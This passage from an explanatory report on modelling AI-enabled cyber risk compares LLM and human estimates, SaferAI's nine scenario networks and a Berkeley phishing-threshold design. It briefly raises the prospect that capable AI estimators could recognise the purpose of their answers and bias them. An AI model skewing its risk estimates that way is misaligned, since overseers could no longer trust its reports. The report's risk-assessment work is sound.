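For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used LLM estimators, each a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one of five invented profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them at their request. Each estimator received the baseline and a benchmark task, broke the task into the steps needed to solve it, and assessed their difficulty. It then made a first estimate, worked through what its bounds would imply, and gave final figures. The researchers used a single round because a second one did not noticeably improve the estimates. A cybersecurity expert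 then checked all the results for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues summarise a separate SaferAI report by Quarks and others (2025) that tested estimators of this kind in four ways. The estimators could use a Cybench task's description to predict roughly how long the task would take people. They gave higher chances of success when the attacker's AI model could solve harder tasks, and their estimates changed in a sensible direction when the attacker became more skilled or the defences stronger. Their estimates also resembled those of the more cautious of the pilot's two groups. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says these estimates are coherent and point in a plausible direction, but that researchers have not yet shown they are accurate.

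Human experts and LLM estimators both assessed the small-firm ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. The LLM estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Murray and colleagues found that the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger when calculated from the human estimates.

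Such a gap can arise because the estimates are multiplied together. If the LLM estimates are 6% lower than the human ones at each of five attack steps, the overall chance of success falls by about 27%. If the LLM estimates for the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack are also half as high, the total is only about 9% of the human figure. Close agreement on probabilities is therefore little reassurance about total risk, since most of the disagreement comes from the other quantities.

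The LLM estimators also agreed with one another more than the people did. The LLM estimators sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which should not happen, since the imagined AI model can solve all the easier tasks too. The researchers suggest they may have reacted to how relevant each task looked. The people saw all the task descriptions together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

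### Would another language model have agreed?

*Scalable Delphi*, by Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, tested this by repeating both human studies with other language models. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's report on the nine scenarios. The table compares median estimates for an AI model that can solve the hardest task shown. The ransom figures come from the first round and the others from the second.

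| Factor | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Ransom, original question | $550,000 | $750,000 | $220,000 | $575,000 |
| Ransom, clearer question | $550,000 | not asked | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 12,000 attempts a year using the human medians, about 8,400 using GPT-5.1's and 157,500 using Claude Opus 4.1's. So SaferAI's worry that LLM estimators are too cautious applies to the one it used but may not apply to others. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 listed much the same obstacles to growth, such as police action and a crowded criminal market, but gave very different estimates of how many gangs would remain.

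The choice of language model affects the estimates more than the choice of profile. In the first round, two profiles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same profile on two models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the difference between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models hardly changed. Five profiles of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are therefore a poor substitute for five independent experts, and their agreement does little to show how certain an estimate is.

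The low ransom figures in the third row came from an ambiguous question. It asked for the average ransom from successful attacks, and the briefing gave both the $550,000 average and the share of victims who pay, 30%. Four of the five profiles on each language model multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' recorded reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again.

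Discussion made the error worse. One Claude Opus 4.1 profile interpreted the question as intended and first estimated $575,000. After receiving the panel's average of $254,000, it cut its estimate to $275,000. A human panel could make the same mistake, but repeating its work would take weeks, while one complete run of the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested language models' estimates against known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a benchmark, showed the models the other agents' scores and asked them to estimate the missing one. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on average, far better than guessing the mean of the other scores. But the ranges they gave contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This is good evidence that language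 models can estimate how AI agents compare with one another, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate how many criminals a better agent would attract, which is where their estimates differ most.

Using AI to estimate the danger of AI is also somewhat circular. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that more capable AI estimators might recognise what their answers are for and bias them. Policymakers might give even accurate AI estimates less weight than those of human experts.

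### What hacking tests leave out

Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, the manipulation of people. Yet SaferAI's invoice-fraud scenario depends on it, so the estimator has to infer from a hacking exercise how convincing the AI model's emails would be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The inference works reasonably well as long as AI models improve at everything at the same time. It would fail for a model whose developer had removed hacking material from its training. Such a model might score poorly on both benchmarks but still write excellent fraudulent emails, so the network would underestimate the risk. The network would overestimate the risk from a specialised hacking model that writes clumsy prose.

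The other objection, from Group B, is that exercises resemble real operations too little. After the pilot, Murray and colleagues concluded that more capture-the-flag tests would not help, and called for uplift studies. Nine months later, SaferAI again relied on Cybench, which consists entirely of capture-the-flag tasks. Its researchers still regard uplift studies as better evidence where they are possible. But researchers cannot recruit a state's best hackers to attack a weapons contractor with and without AI, and they cannot run an uplift study on an AI model that does not exist yet.

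Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses. An uplift study is suited to testing whether a new AI model helps novices, but determining in advance the level of ability at which the risk becomes unacceptable requires a scale that extends beyond present models, and benchmarks provide one. The drawback is that the estimates then depend mostly on expert opinion, and the pilot showed how widely two groups can differ in interpreting the same test result.

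In an online exchange in 2026, a critic argued that benchmark scores reveal little about the likely impact of a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, and that experts would do better with a detailed description of what it can do. Jakub Krys, a SaferAI researcher, largely agreed. He said that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of the approach, and that experts had complained that some tasks had little to do with the attack step they were estimating. SaferAI plans to add results from cyber ranges (simulated networks) and analysis of transcripts, incident records and other public evidence.

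A cyber range addresses much of Group B's complaint because the AI has to connect many steps. It may also make ranking easier, because an attacker on a simulated network usually has to complete one stage before reaching the next. It leaves out the manipulation of people unless its designers include it. Incident records capture real crime, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that they rarely show whether the attacker used AI.

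More indicators also mean more work for the experts. An expert makes five estimates for a factor that depends on one benchmark with five levels, but 25 for a factor that depends on two such benchmarks. Ten factors would then require 250 estimates instead of 50. SaferAI might avoid this by first combining several test results into one measure of a broader skill, or by asking only about the combinations most likely to matter.

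### Which level today's models match

SaferAI calculated its results for two levels of AI capability. The "state of the art" level, set in October 2025, corresponds to scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The "saturated" level describes an AI model that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks.

The first level was out of date before the report appeared in December. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the testing company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), reports that the best Cybench score had reached 82% in November. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93%, or about 37 of the 40 tasks. Today's strongest models therefore match the saturated level on Cybench or come very close to it.

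It is less clear how well today's models perform on BountyBench. In December 2025 its leaderboard still showed 12.5% as the best detection score, but every AI model on it dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier. CyberGym, which also uses flaws in real software, gives some idea of how much models have improved since then. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind SaferAI's Cybench figure, solved 28.9% of CyberGym's tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 66.6%. Today's models are therefore almost certainly well above SaferAI's "state of the art" level on BountyBench, though the scores do not show how close they are to saturation.

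This matters because the number of gangs and the attempts per gang, the two factors on which estimators disagree most, depend on BountyBench. The factors that depend on Cybench, by contrast, are already at or near their highest values, so the network would give almost the same ransoms and recovery costs for Claude Opus 4.6 as for a far more capable successor. Cybench would no longer meet SaferAI's condition that the best models score well below the maximum.

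## What the nine models estimate

Murray and colleagues ran each of their nine networks at three levels of AI capability: the baseline, the best AI of late 2025, and an AI model that solves every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated annual loss was higher with late-2025 AI than without it. In the other two it was lower, probably in large part because of how the researchers turned estimates into averages.

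### From best guesses to a distribution of losses

Murray and colleagues combine the experts' estimates by simulation rather than by multiplying their best guesses. Experts asked for a best guess tend to give the mode, the single most likely value, and the product of several modes is generally not the mode, median or average of the total. The simulation draws values from beta and PERT curves fitted to the experts' answers, and takes all the values in each draw from one expert so that related opinions stay together. For ransomware against small firms, they ran 100,000 draws.

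The computer draws each factor independently from a given expert's curves. A copula, a function that describes how variables move together, can represent links between factors, such as lucrative attacks attracting new gangs. In a discussion under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the SaferAI team says that experts would also have to estimate the copula's parameters, and that poor estimates might do more harm than good.

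Each draw gives one possible value for the average annual loss, so the spread of the draws shows how unsure the experts are about that average, not how much losses vary from year to year. If 5% of the draws are above $1 billion, there is a 5% chance that the average exceeds $1 billion. This does not mean that losses will pass $1 billion in one year out of twenty.

### Ransomware against small firms, in dollars

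Murray and colleagues give dollar results in a table for only one scenario with AI, ransomware against small firms. These figures come from LLM estimators.

| Result | AI level | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Late 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15.1% |
| | Saturation | 1.3% | 4.4% | 17.6% |
| Annual recovery costs | Late 2025 | $6.2 million | $77 million | $1.38 billion |
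| | Saturation | $22 million | $155 million | $2.29 billion |
| Annual ransoms | Late 2025 | $1.3 million | $20 million | $374 million |
| | Saturation | $4.2 million | $37 million | $673 million |
| Total annual loss | Late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| | Saturation | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The baseline loss of $102 million and the most likely loss with late-2025 AI, $103 million, are different statistics, so comparing them doesn't show how much difference AI made. The baseline comes from multiplying the most likely value of each factor, while the $103 million is the peak of the simulated distribution.

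With late-2025 AI, multiplying the most likely values for the nine attack steps gives a chance of success of about 11%, but the simulated distribution of that chance peaks at 1.6%. The nine steps rarely all take their most likely values in the same simulation draw, and a single low value makes the whole product low.

A fairer comparison uses the baseline's method at all three levels:

| Most likely value | Baseline | Late 2025 | Saturation |
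|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success, all steps multiplied | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Annual loss | $104 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |
| Multiple of baseline | 1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

On this measure, late-2025 AI multiplies the loss by about 2.5, and saturation multiplies it by nearly 6. A small part of the increase is an artifact of curve fitting. The estimators gave no new figures for the four steps that were already at least 85% likely to succeed, so the values for those steps should have stayed the same. Yet the most likely value for discovery fell from 85% to 81%, and the one for exfiltration rose from 85% to 91%. Together, the shifts in the four steps raise the product by about 5%.

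The late-2025 level is itself only a rough description of real AI. On BountyBench, the best agent had detected five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st on SaferAI's list of 47 tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then summed the ranks from the easiest task upward, stopping at the 14th (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105) because the next would have taken the sum past 113. The network therefore treats an agent that solved five tasks as one that reliably solves the 14 easiest, although it had solved only two of those 14.

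The human experts estimated much larger increases than the LLM estimators for the same scenario, and their distribution was more lopsided. Its average was higher than the 75th percentile, so at least three-quarters of the draws were below the average. The humans' estimates were higher even though they imagined a less capable AI model on Cybench. Their late-2025 level corresponded to a task that took the fastest human team 11 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for the LLM estimators' level.

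For the human estimates, *Quantitative AI risk assessment* charts the median loss, which also rises at each level. A few extreme draws can greatly raise an average but hardly move a median, so the two can increase by very different amounts even when they come from the same estimates.

### The nine scenarios compared

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues published charts of the results but no table of values. The main chart divides the average loss with AI by the average baseline loss, so it gives multiples instead of dollars. SaferAI has said that it will release all nine models with their estimates. The published text supports the following comparison between the baseline and late-2025 AI:

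| Scenario | Average annual loss | Chance of success | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher, with the largest increase | Higher | One of the two largest increases in attacks |
| Data theft with bought passwords | Higher | No improvement | One of the two largest increases in attacks |
| Theft and sale of login details | Higher | Higher | |
| Denial of service | Higher | Higher | |
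| Ransomware, small firm | Higher | Higher | More gangs |
| Ransomware, large firm | Lower | Higher | Hardly any more gangs |
| Sabotage, small utility | Higher | Higher | |
| Sabotage, large utility | Higher | Higher | |
| Espionage | Lower | Lower | All four risk factors fell |

LLM estimators attributed the large increase for phishing to the fact that existing AI models could already write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. These are the main tasks in that scenario, and an amateur working alone has little time for them. In these results, AI does not consistently help amateurs more than states, or the reverse. The scenarios also differ in their victims and methods, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the attacker's skill.

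Estimated losses rise further at saturation, when AI can solve every benchmark task. The estimators often mention a narrow obstacle that AI has not yet overcome. In the large-utility scenario, they consistently wrote that late-2025 AI could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model at saturation probably could. With an obstacle like this, the estimated loss may change little over several levels of capability and then rise steeply. Today's strongest models have roughly reached saturation on Cybench, so the same networks would probably give higher estimates now than they did for late 2025.

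The chart's error bars cover the middle half of the draws with AI, each divided by the average baseline. They leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is large. In the small-firm ransomware model, for example, the baseline number of gangs ranges from 1 to 40. Each multiple is therefore more uncertain than the bars show.

### Why two scenarios became less dangerous

The estimated losses from espionage and from ransomware against large firms were lower with late-2025 AI than without AI. Murray and colleagues think two factors together explain this.

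In the LLM-generated estimates, late-2025 AI hinders some attackers because it could mislead them and slow their operations, particularly in espionage and in setting ransoms for large firms. Small reductions in the model's risk factors compound. If each of the four factors falls by 5%, the expected annual loss falls by about 19%.

AI would reduce the risk only if attackers kept using it without noticing that it made them less effective. That is plausible for an inexperienced criminal but hard to believe of the most capable spies, who could stop using it. The estimators acknowledged that such a group could probably limit the problem. Murray and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic report on an espionage campaign orchestrated by AI.

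The other reason is that the estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which can lower an average even when the best guesses stay the same. The average of a PERT distribution depends on its minimum and maximum as well as its most likely value, which has four times the weight of each limit.

If a factor's most likely value is 200 and its outer limits are 75 and 500, its average is (75 + 4 × 200 + 500) ÷ 6, or about 229. The average is higher than 200 because the range extends much further above 200 than below it. If an estimator who thinks AI makes no difference keeps 200 as the best guess but gives a range from 150 to 250, the average falls to 200, a drop of 13%.

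If the same thing happens to four factors, their product falls by about 42%, even though every best guess is unchanged. The estimator would have to raise each best guess by about 15% to keep the expected loss the same. So an estimator who expected AI to help a little with everything could still produce a model in which AI reduced the risk.

The distortion can also work the other way, making AI seem to help attackers even if the estimator thought it made no difference. In the small-firm ransomware model, the baseline range for gaining administrator rights is 25% to 90%, with a most likely value of 70%. If the ends of the range are treated as outer limits, the average is about 66%. A symmetrical range around 70% would raise the average to 70%. The quantities in these models tend to have long upper tails, so the distortion is more likely to lower estimated losses overall, but some of the increases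 in individual attack steps could also be artefacts.

Human modellers estimated the baseline ranges and language models estimated the others, so the comparison mixes the effect of AI with differences in how people and models estimate. The researchers could have avoided much of this by having the language models estimate a baseline too, in the same format, which would probably have given the ranges on both sides similar shapes. The same problem affects the seven scenarios in which the loss rose, and their true increases may be larger than the charts show.

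In the large-firm ransomware scenario, the chance of success rose, the number of gangs hardly changed and the number of successful attacks grew modestly. The fall in the total therefore probably comes from the damage per attack, which fits the estimators' doubts about how much AI helps with ransoms. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell.

### More attacks, better attacks or costlier attacks

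Murray and colleagues separate two kinds of uplift that can have different consequences for defenders:

*success uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ baseline chance of success*

*volume uplift = (gangs × attempts per gang with AI) ÷ (gangs × attempts per gang in the baseline)*

In the small-firm ransomware model, the most likely values for late-2025 AI are a success uplift of about 1.7 and a volume uplift of about 1.3. At saturation, both are about 2.2. A firm facing more attacks of the same quality must handle more alerts and incidents, but its defences stop the same share of attacks. If the attacks get better, a larger share gets through. The attackers also waste less money on failures, which may draw more criminals to that kind of attack.

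Success uplift was higher at saturation than with late-2025 AI in every scenario except espionage, where it was about the same. At both levels, volume uplift was largest for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords. Late-2025 AI did not improve the chance of success in the data-theft scenario, so the extra risk there came from more attacks or more damage per attack.

To compare all four risk factors, the researchers used Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's result among its members. It averages what each member adds over every order in which they could join. The order matters because the risk factors multiply. Suppose a scenario costs $100 million a year, and AI doubles the number of gangs and raises the damage per attack by half, bringing the total to $300 million. If the number of gangs rises first, that increase adds $100 million and the increase in damage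 per attack adds another $100 million. If damage per attack rises first, it adds $50 million and the increase in gangs adds $150 million.

Logarithms remove this dependence, because they turn multiplication into addition. Each factor's contribution is then the logarithm of its own increase:

*share = log(value with AI ÷ baseline value) ÷ sum of the sizes of all four logarithms*

In the example, the gangs account for 63% of the change and the damage for 37%, whichever comes first. A factor that falls gets a negative share. Applied to the most likely values in the small-firm ransomware model, the formula gives:

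| Factor | Share of change, late 2025 | Share of change, saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 59% | 46% |
| Gangs | 20% | 33% |
| Damage per success | 13% | 9% |
| Attempts per gang | 8% | 13% |

Murray and colleagues use averages instead of most likely values, so their shares for this scenario will differ. They find that no factor dominates across all nine scenarios, and the same factor can account for most of the change in one and contribute negatively in another. The number of attempts per attacker is the only factor that is never the largest contributor. According to the LLM estimators, more attempts would bring a greater risk of detection by the police, and attackers lacked the infrastructure for many more.

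The human experts had a similar debate about ransomware. Some argued that finding flaws and writing exploits take up most of a gang's time and that AI could cut that time drastically. Others thought a gang might choose not to attack more often because more attacks would attract attention. On the number of gangs, some said the hardest barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. LockBit, for instance, demanded a one-bitcoin deposit from its affiliates. New gangs could work without an established operation, but victims might not take threats from an unknown gang seriously.

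Several experts doubted that technical ability would affect ransoms much, since gangs already base their demands on what a company can afford, and a much larger demand might put it out of business. Others thought AI could make extortion nastier, for example by helping criminals threaten hospital patients. The chance that a victim pays was one of the questions they disagreed on most. Some pointed out that newer training methods can make an AI model much better at programming without making it a better writer or negotiator, so hacking tests are now less useful for predicting how well a model negotiates.

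The four Shapley shares do not measure how large the uplift is, because their sizes add up to 100% whether AI raises the loss by 5% or multiplies it by ten. The shares are more extreme with late-2025 AI than at saturation, perhaps because the total change is smaller, so one odd estimate can make up much of it.

### Which attack steps gain most

Murray and colleagues applied the same method to the steps of each attack. Five tactics contributed more than the others: initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact. In their summary, they highlight execution, impact and initial access, though even these contributions vary a good deal. Initial access is among the largest contributors in many scenarios, but its share is negative in some.

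The choice of questions partly determined this ranking. In the small-firm ransomware model, SaferAI requested estimates with AI only for these five tactics, so the other four could not show any meaningful gain. Tactics that do not appear in a scenario, such as lateral movement in phishing, count as zero. The ranking shows where the networks allow AI to help, and it may miss help with preparation or with staying hidden.

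At the workshop on small-firm ransomware, the human experts expected different patterns of improvement:

- **Initial access:** Little gain from the easier BountyBench tasks, then a jump once AI can exploit real flaws, with chances of success close to 100% in some estimates.
- **Execution:** A steadier rise. AI might first help the weaker gangs and raise the average that way, but weaker gangs may also carry out fewer of the attacks.
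- **Privilege escalation:** A slight rise, with wide disagreement about harder tasks. Some thought success depends mainly on how the victim has set up its systems. Others thought AI could help gangs find their way around poorly defended networks and act before anyone noticed.
- **Lateral movement:** A wide spread of estimates. The hardest Cybench tasks require long chains of reasoning and much trial and error, which should help an attacker, but trial and error inside a victim's network can also set off alarms.
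- **Impact:** Little change at first, then a steep rise. A gang that has completed every earlier step knows the network well, and mainly backups or strong security software could still stop it.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* later analyzed these experts' estimates, separating the steps that AI improves most from those at which attackers fail most. With late-2025 AI, most of the improvement in the chance of success comes from privilege escalation and little from lateral movement. At saturation, the gains are spread more evenly across the steps.

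To find where attackers fail, the researchers use a measure called surprisal. An event with a low probability is more surprising, so a step with a low chance of success contributes more to the surprise of seeing the whole attack succeed:

*share of surprisal = −log(chance of success at one step) ÷ sum of −log(chance) over all steps*

Using the baseline's most likely values, execution accounts for about 25% of the total and initial access for about 19%. In the analysis, initial access also ranks second, both in the baseline and with late-2025 AI. At saturation, initial access becomes less of an obstacle, and privilege escalation and lateral movement become comparatively harder.

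Privilege escalation is a bigger obstacle than lateral movement in the baseline, but the order reverses with late-2025 AI. The baseline's most likely values for the chance of success are 70% for privilege escalation and 65% for lateral movement, which by themselves would make lateral movement the bigger obstacle there too. Privilege escalation probably ranks first in the baseline because its range goes down to 25%, compared with 50% for lateral movement, so it can have the lower average. A defender who used these results to decide which step to protect might therefore be responding more to the modellers' uncertainty about a step than to its difficulty.

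### Small and large victims

In the paired scenarios, the estimated number of ransomware gangs attacking small firms rises as AI improves, while the number attacking large firms hardly changes. Successful attacks also increase much more among small firms. There is therefore little sign in these estimates that AI would lead gangs to move on to larger firms.

This is weak evidence that large firms are safe. The large-firm model is one of the two whose estimated loss fell with late-2025 AI, and narrower ranges could have lowered its average number of gangs too.

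The results for utilities are more mixed. The number of groups attacking large utilities rises relative to the number attacking small ones, especially between late-2025 AI and saturation, which is consistent with target uplift. But successful attacks increase less against large utilities than against small ones, possibly because AI encourages more groups to try a difficult target without giving all of them the means to succeed. Murray and colleagues conclude that measuring target uplift will require models built more directly for the purpose.

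### What an average can hide

In almost every scenario, the distribution of possible losses becomes wider and flatter as AI improves. Murray and colleagues also measured how much each factor contributes to this uncertainty by testing how far the distribution changes when that factor is known. All four contributed similar amounts, so better data on just one, such as the number of gangs, would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

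The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, especially because using LLMs as estimators is still experimental and nobody has compared the models' results with records of real incidents. They think the results can already help with relative judgements, such as which risks to deal with first. That is reasonable for large differences, but even the direction of a change can depend on the shape of the ranges. This happened with the espionage result, which a defence contractor could misread as showing that AI had made spying less of a threat.

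A more basic difficulty is that rare, extreme losses can make up much of an average. Suppose 100 attacks succeed every year. Most cost about $1 million each, but one in a thousand hits a company that many others depend on and costs $1 billion. The ordinary attacks cost about $100 million a year in total. The extreme ones happen only about once in ten years, but they add another $100 million to the annual average. An estimate based on a decade without an extreme attack would be about half the true average.

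ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, warns that cyber losses have heavy tails, meaning extreme losses are much more common than in a bell-shaped distribution. It adds that the pattern of losses changes as technology and behaviour change. Both make past averages an unreliable guide to future losses.

SaferAI's method is poorly suited to such losses. It asks experts for a plausible range around the average damage, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to judge intuitively how likely and how large the extremes are. The PERT distribution also has a fixed upper limit for each expert, so the simulation can't draw a value above that limit and will miss a billion-dollar attack if every expert overlooks it. The simulated totals do have a long upper tail, but it comes from multiplying several uncertain factors and from differences between experts.

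Even without such events, the upper end of the distribution strongly affects the average. In the small-firm ransomware model with late-2025 AI, 5% of the draws are above $1.75 billion. These draws add at least $87 million to the average loss (0.05 × $1.75 billion), nearly as much as the most likely total of $103 million. Relatively small changes in the experts' highest values could therefore change the average considerably.

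The human experts' distributions became more heavy-tailed as the AI they imagined became more capable, but the LLM estimators' distributions showed no such pattern. All the other scenarios with AI rely on LLM estimators, so those models may understate how much the chance of very large losses grows as AI becomes more capable.

Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the extremes separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. The present simulations can estimate the chance that the average annual loss is above $1 billion, but a government preparing for a disaster also needs the chance that a single year, or a single attack, causes that much damage. Halstead and Righetti asked their experts directly about the chance of a highly damaging computer worm attack, and report both the expected annual damage and the probability of at least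 one attack causing $10 billion or more.

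## A phishing network used to set risk thresholds

SaferAI's networks estimate how much damage a kind of attack does in a year. A company deciding whether to release an AI model also has to judge whether the risk is higher than society should accept. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity propose using a Bayesian network for that judgement. They sketch a network for phishing but do not fill it with estimates of real risk.

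### How quantitative companies' thresholds are

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in developers' frameworks and found that few were numerical. The exceptions include Magic's tenfold fall in cost and Meta's month of expert work, neither of which is a probability. xAI's $1 billion in damage defines a catastrophe rather than a cyber threshold, and for cyber risks the company relied at the time on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without setting a threshold.

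The frameworks agree more closely on what to look for. They mention the attacker's skill, new attack strategies, exploits for unknown flaws, attacks on infrastructure, operations with several stages, and automation of the whole attack. Jackson and colleagues want to break each of these into measurable variables.

They object to strict cut-offs, which treat a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous. They also object to using the AI already available as the baseline, as many companies do, instead of a world without AI. If each new model could add 10% to the risk from the one before, seven releases would nearly double the risk, and no single release would look alarming. Thresholds that describe spectacular feats, such as breaking into a fully patched network without human help, can also miss gradual improvements that AI may bring to ordinary crimes such as phishing.

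### The variables and the evidence for them

Jackson and colleagues start with a sample threshold written as a sentence. An AI model crosses it if its knowledge, use of tools and ease of access change attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if they change the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically. The researchers admit that this wording keeps some of the vagueness they criticise. The network is meant to remove that vagueness by replacing the sentence with variables, each with a few possible states and a probability for each state.

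In the phishing diagram, the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. One variable on the attacker's side is "AI Linguistic Mastery", or how well the AI writes. On the defender's side, "Technical Email Filtering" describes the software meant to block the email. The probability that the employee opens it depends on the combination of variables like these, since even a persuasive email does no harm if the filter catches it.

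The full threshold would need more variables. One of them, the increase in phishing volume due to AI, has four possible states. The probabilities of these states might depend on how easily criminals can get AI tools for attacks and on how well current detection works.

The researchers look for variables in four areas, three of which they take from a review by Schmitt and Flechais of AI's role in social engineering. For each area, they cite or recommend evidence about both attackers and defences:

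| What AI may improve | Evidence about attackers | Evidence about defences |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic content | Trials of how many people click on AI-written emails | Tests in which specialists try to get AI-made content past filters |
| Targeting and personalisation | Standard AI benchmarks; intelligence on attackers' current methods | Loss of detection accuracy when emails are personalised; studies of staff training |
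| Automated attack infrastructure | Tests of planning, tool use and autonomous action; price and availability of criminal AI services | Time needed to contain an attack; how often organisations update their defences |
| Volume and scope | Past numbers of attacks; criminals' access to powerful models; uplift studies at several skill levels | How often AI models refuse harmful requests; cost of defences and the chance that firms apply them properly |

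Much of the evidence in the Berkeley design comes from sources other than tests of AI models, such as trials with human recipients. These trials measure persuasion directly, which is an advantage over SaferAI's phishing model, whose estimators had to infer the quality of fraudulent emails from hacking exercises. But the Berkeley design needs many kinds of data, all of which must be collected again as AI models and defences change.

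### Measured and illustrative numbers

The case study cites an experiment by Heiding and others in which 54% of recipients clicked on a link in AI-written, personalised emails, compared with 12% in a control group. The AI did about as well as human experts. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. The case study also cites FBI figures for 2024 of 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing, with more than $70 million in reported losses.

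None of these figures can go straight into the network. The experiment measured clicks, but the outcome in the diagram is opening the email. The detection rate comes from a test, and criminals can rewrite their messages until they get through. FBI complaints leave out unreported crimes and do not show how much of the phishing involved AI.

The diagram only illustrates what such a network would look like, and its probabilities are not estimates of real risk. Jackson and colleagues call their small trial networks "toy" models. They conclude that there is no standard method for turning an evaluation result into a probability. SaferAI had the same problem and used expert estimates.

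Where data are scarce, they suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small imaginary sample. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of employees would click and is confident enough for the estimate to count as 20 observations, 6 of them clicks. If a trial then records 50 clicks among 100 people, the combined estimate is 56 out of 120, or 47%. If the expert's estimate counted as 200 observations, the result would be 110 out of 300, or 37%. The weight given to the expert's estimate therefore matters a good deal until there are enough real data.

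### How new evidence changes the estimate

Jackson and colleagues describe how a network updates its probabilities but do not publish a worked calculation. The following example uses measured click rates of 54% and 12%, and all the other numbers are invented.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI model criminals use can write phishing emails as well as an expert. If it can, 54% of employees who receive an email click on the link, and otherwise 12% do. There is an 80% chance that a typical company has a strong filter, which blocks 90% of these emails, and a 20% chance that it has a weak one, which blocks half. The chance that an email leads to a click is then:

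| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes at expert level | 5.4% | 27% |
| AI writes less well | 1.2% | 6% |

Weighting each result by the probability of its combination gives the overall chance of a click:

*0.24 × 5.4% + 0.06 × 27% + 0.56 × 1.2% + 0.14 × 6% ≈ 4.4%*

Now the AI model passes a writing test. Models that write at expert level pass this test 80% of the time, and weaker ones pass it 20% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the model writes at expert level:

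*P(expert level, given a pass) = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%*

Replacing 30% with 63% raises the estimated chance of a click from 4.4% to 6.9%. The test did not measure clicks, but it changed the estimate because the network links writing ability to clicks.

Analysts can also use the same network to infer causes from effects, which is called diagnostic analysis. If an employee has clicked on a phishing email and nobody has tested the AI model, the chance that the company has a weak filter rises from 20% to 56%, and the chance that the AI writes at expert level rises from 30% to 66%.

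An analyst can also assume a variable is in a particular state to see how much it matters. The original 4.4% would rise to 12.3% if the filter were certain to be weak, and to 9.7% if the AI were certain to write at expert level. In this example, a company should worry more about its filter than about the AI's writing skill. Jackson and colleagues want to use such comparisons to find which advance in AI would be most likely to breach a threshold, and which defence would reduce the risk most.

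Someone monitoring a risk threshold has to use evidence about any part of the network, whether it is a test result, a survey of email filters or a report of a break-in. SaferAI's networks cannot use all of this evidence, because Murray and colleagues built them to run only forwards, from test results to annual losses.

This flexibility requires many more numbers, the same difficulty that discouraged SaferAI from using detailed attack trees. For example, a variable with four states needs 192 probabilities if it depends on three other four-state variables.

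The Berkeley diagram also stops much earlier in the attack than SaferAI's phishing scenario, which ends with a diverted payment. The Berkeley researchers would have to add the later stages and the damage before they could judge whether the harm is intolerable.

### From a probability to a threshold

In the Berkeley design, the threshold is a variable with states from "Low" to "Intolerable", and the network calculates a probability for each. Someone still has to decide how much harm counts as intolerable, and how likely that state must be before a company or government acts.

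Suppose officials in the hypothetical example decide that phishing is intolerable if more than 20% of emails lead to a click. Only an expert-level AI model combined with a weak filter exceeds that level. The chance of this combination is 6% before the writing test and about 13% after it. If the officials also decide to restrict an AI model once this chance passes 10%, the test result triggers the restriction. The average click rate is still only 6.9%, so a rule that applied the 20% limit to the average would not restrict the model.

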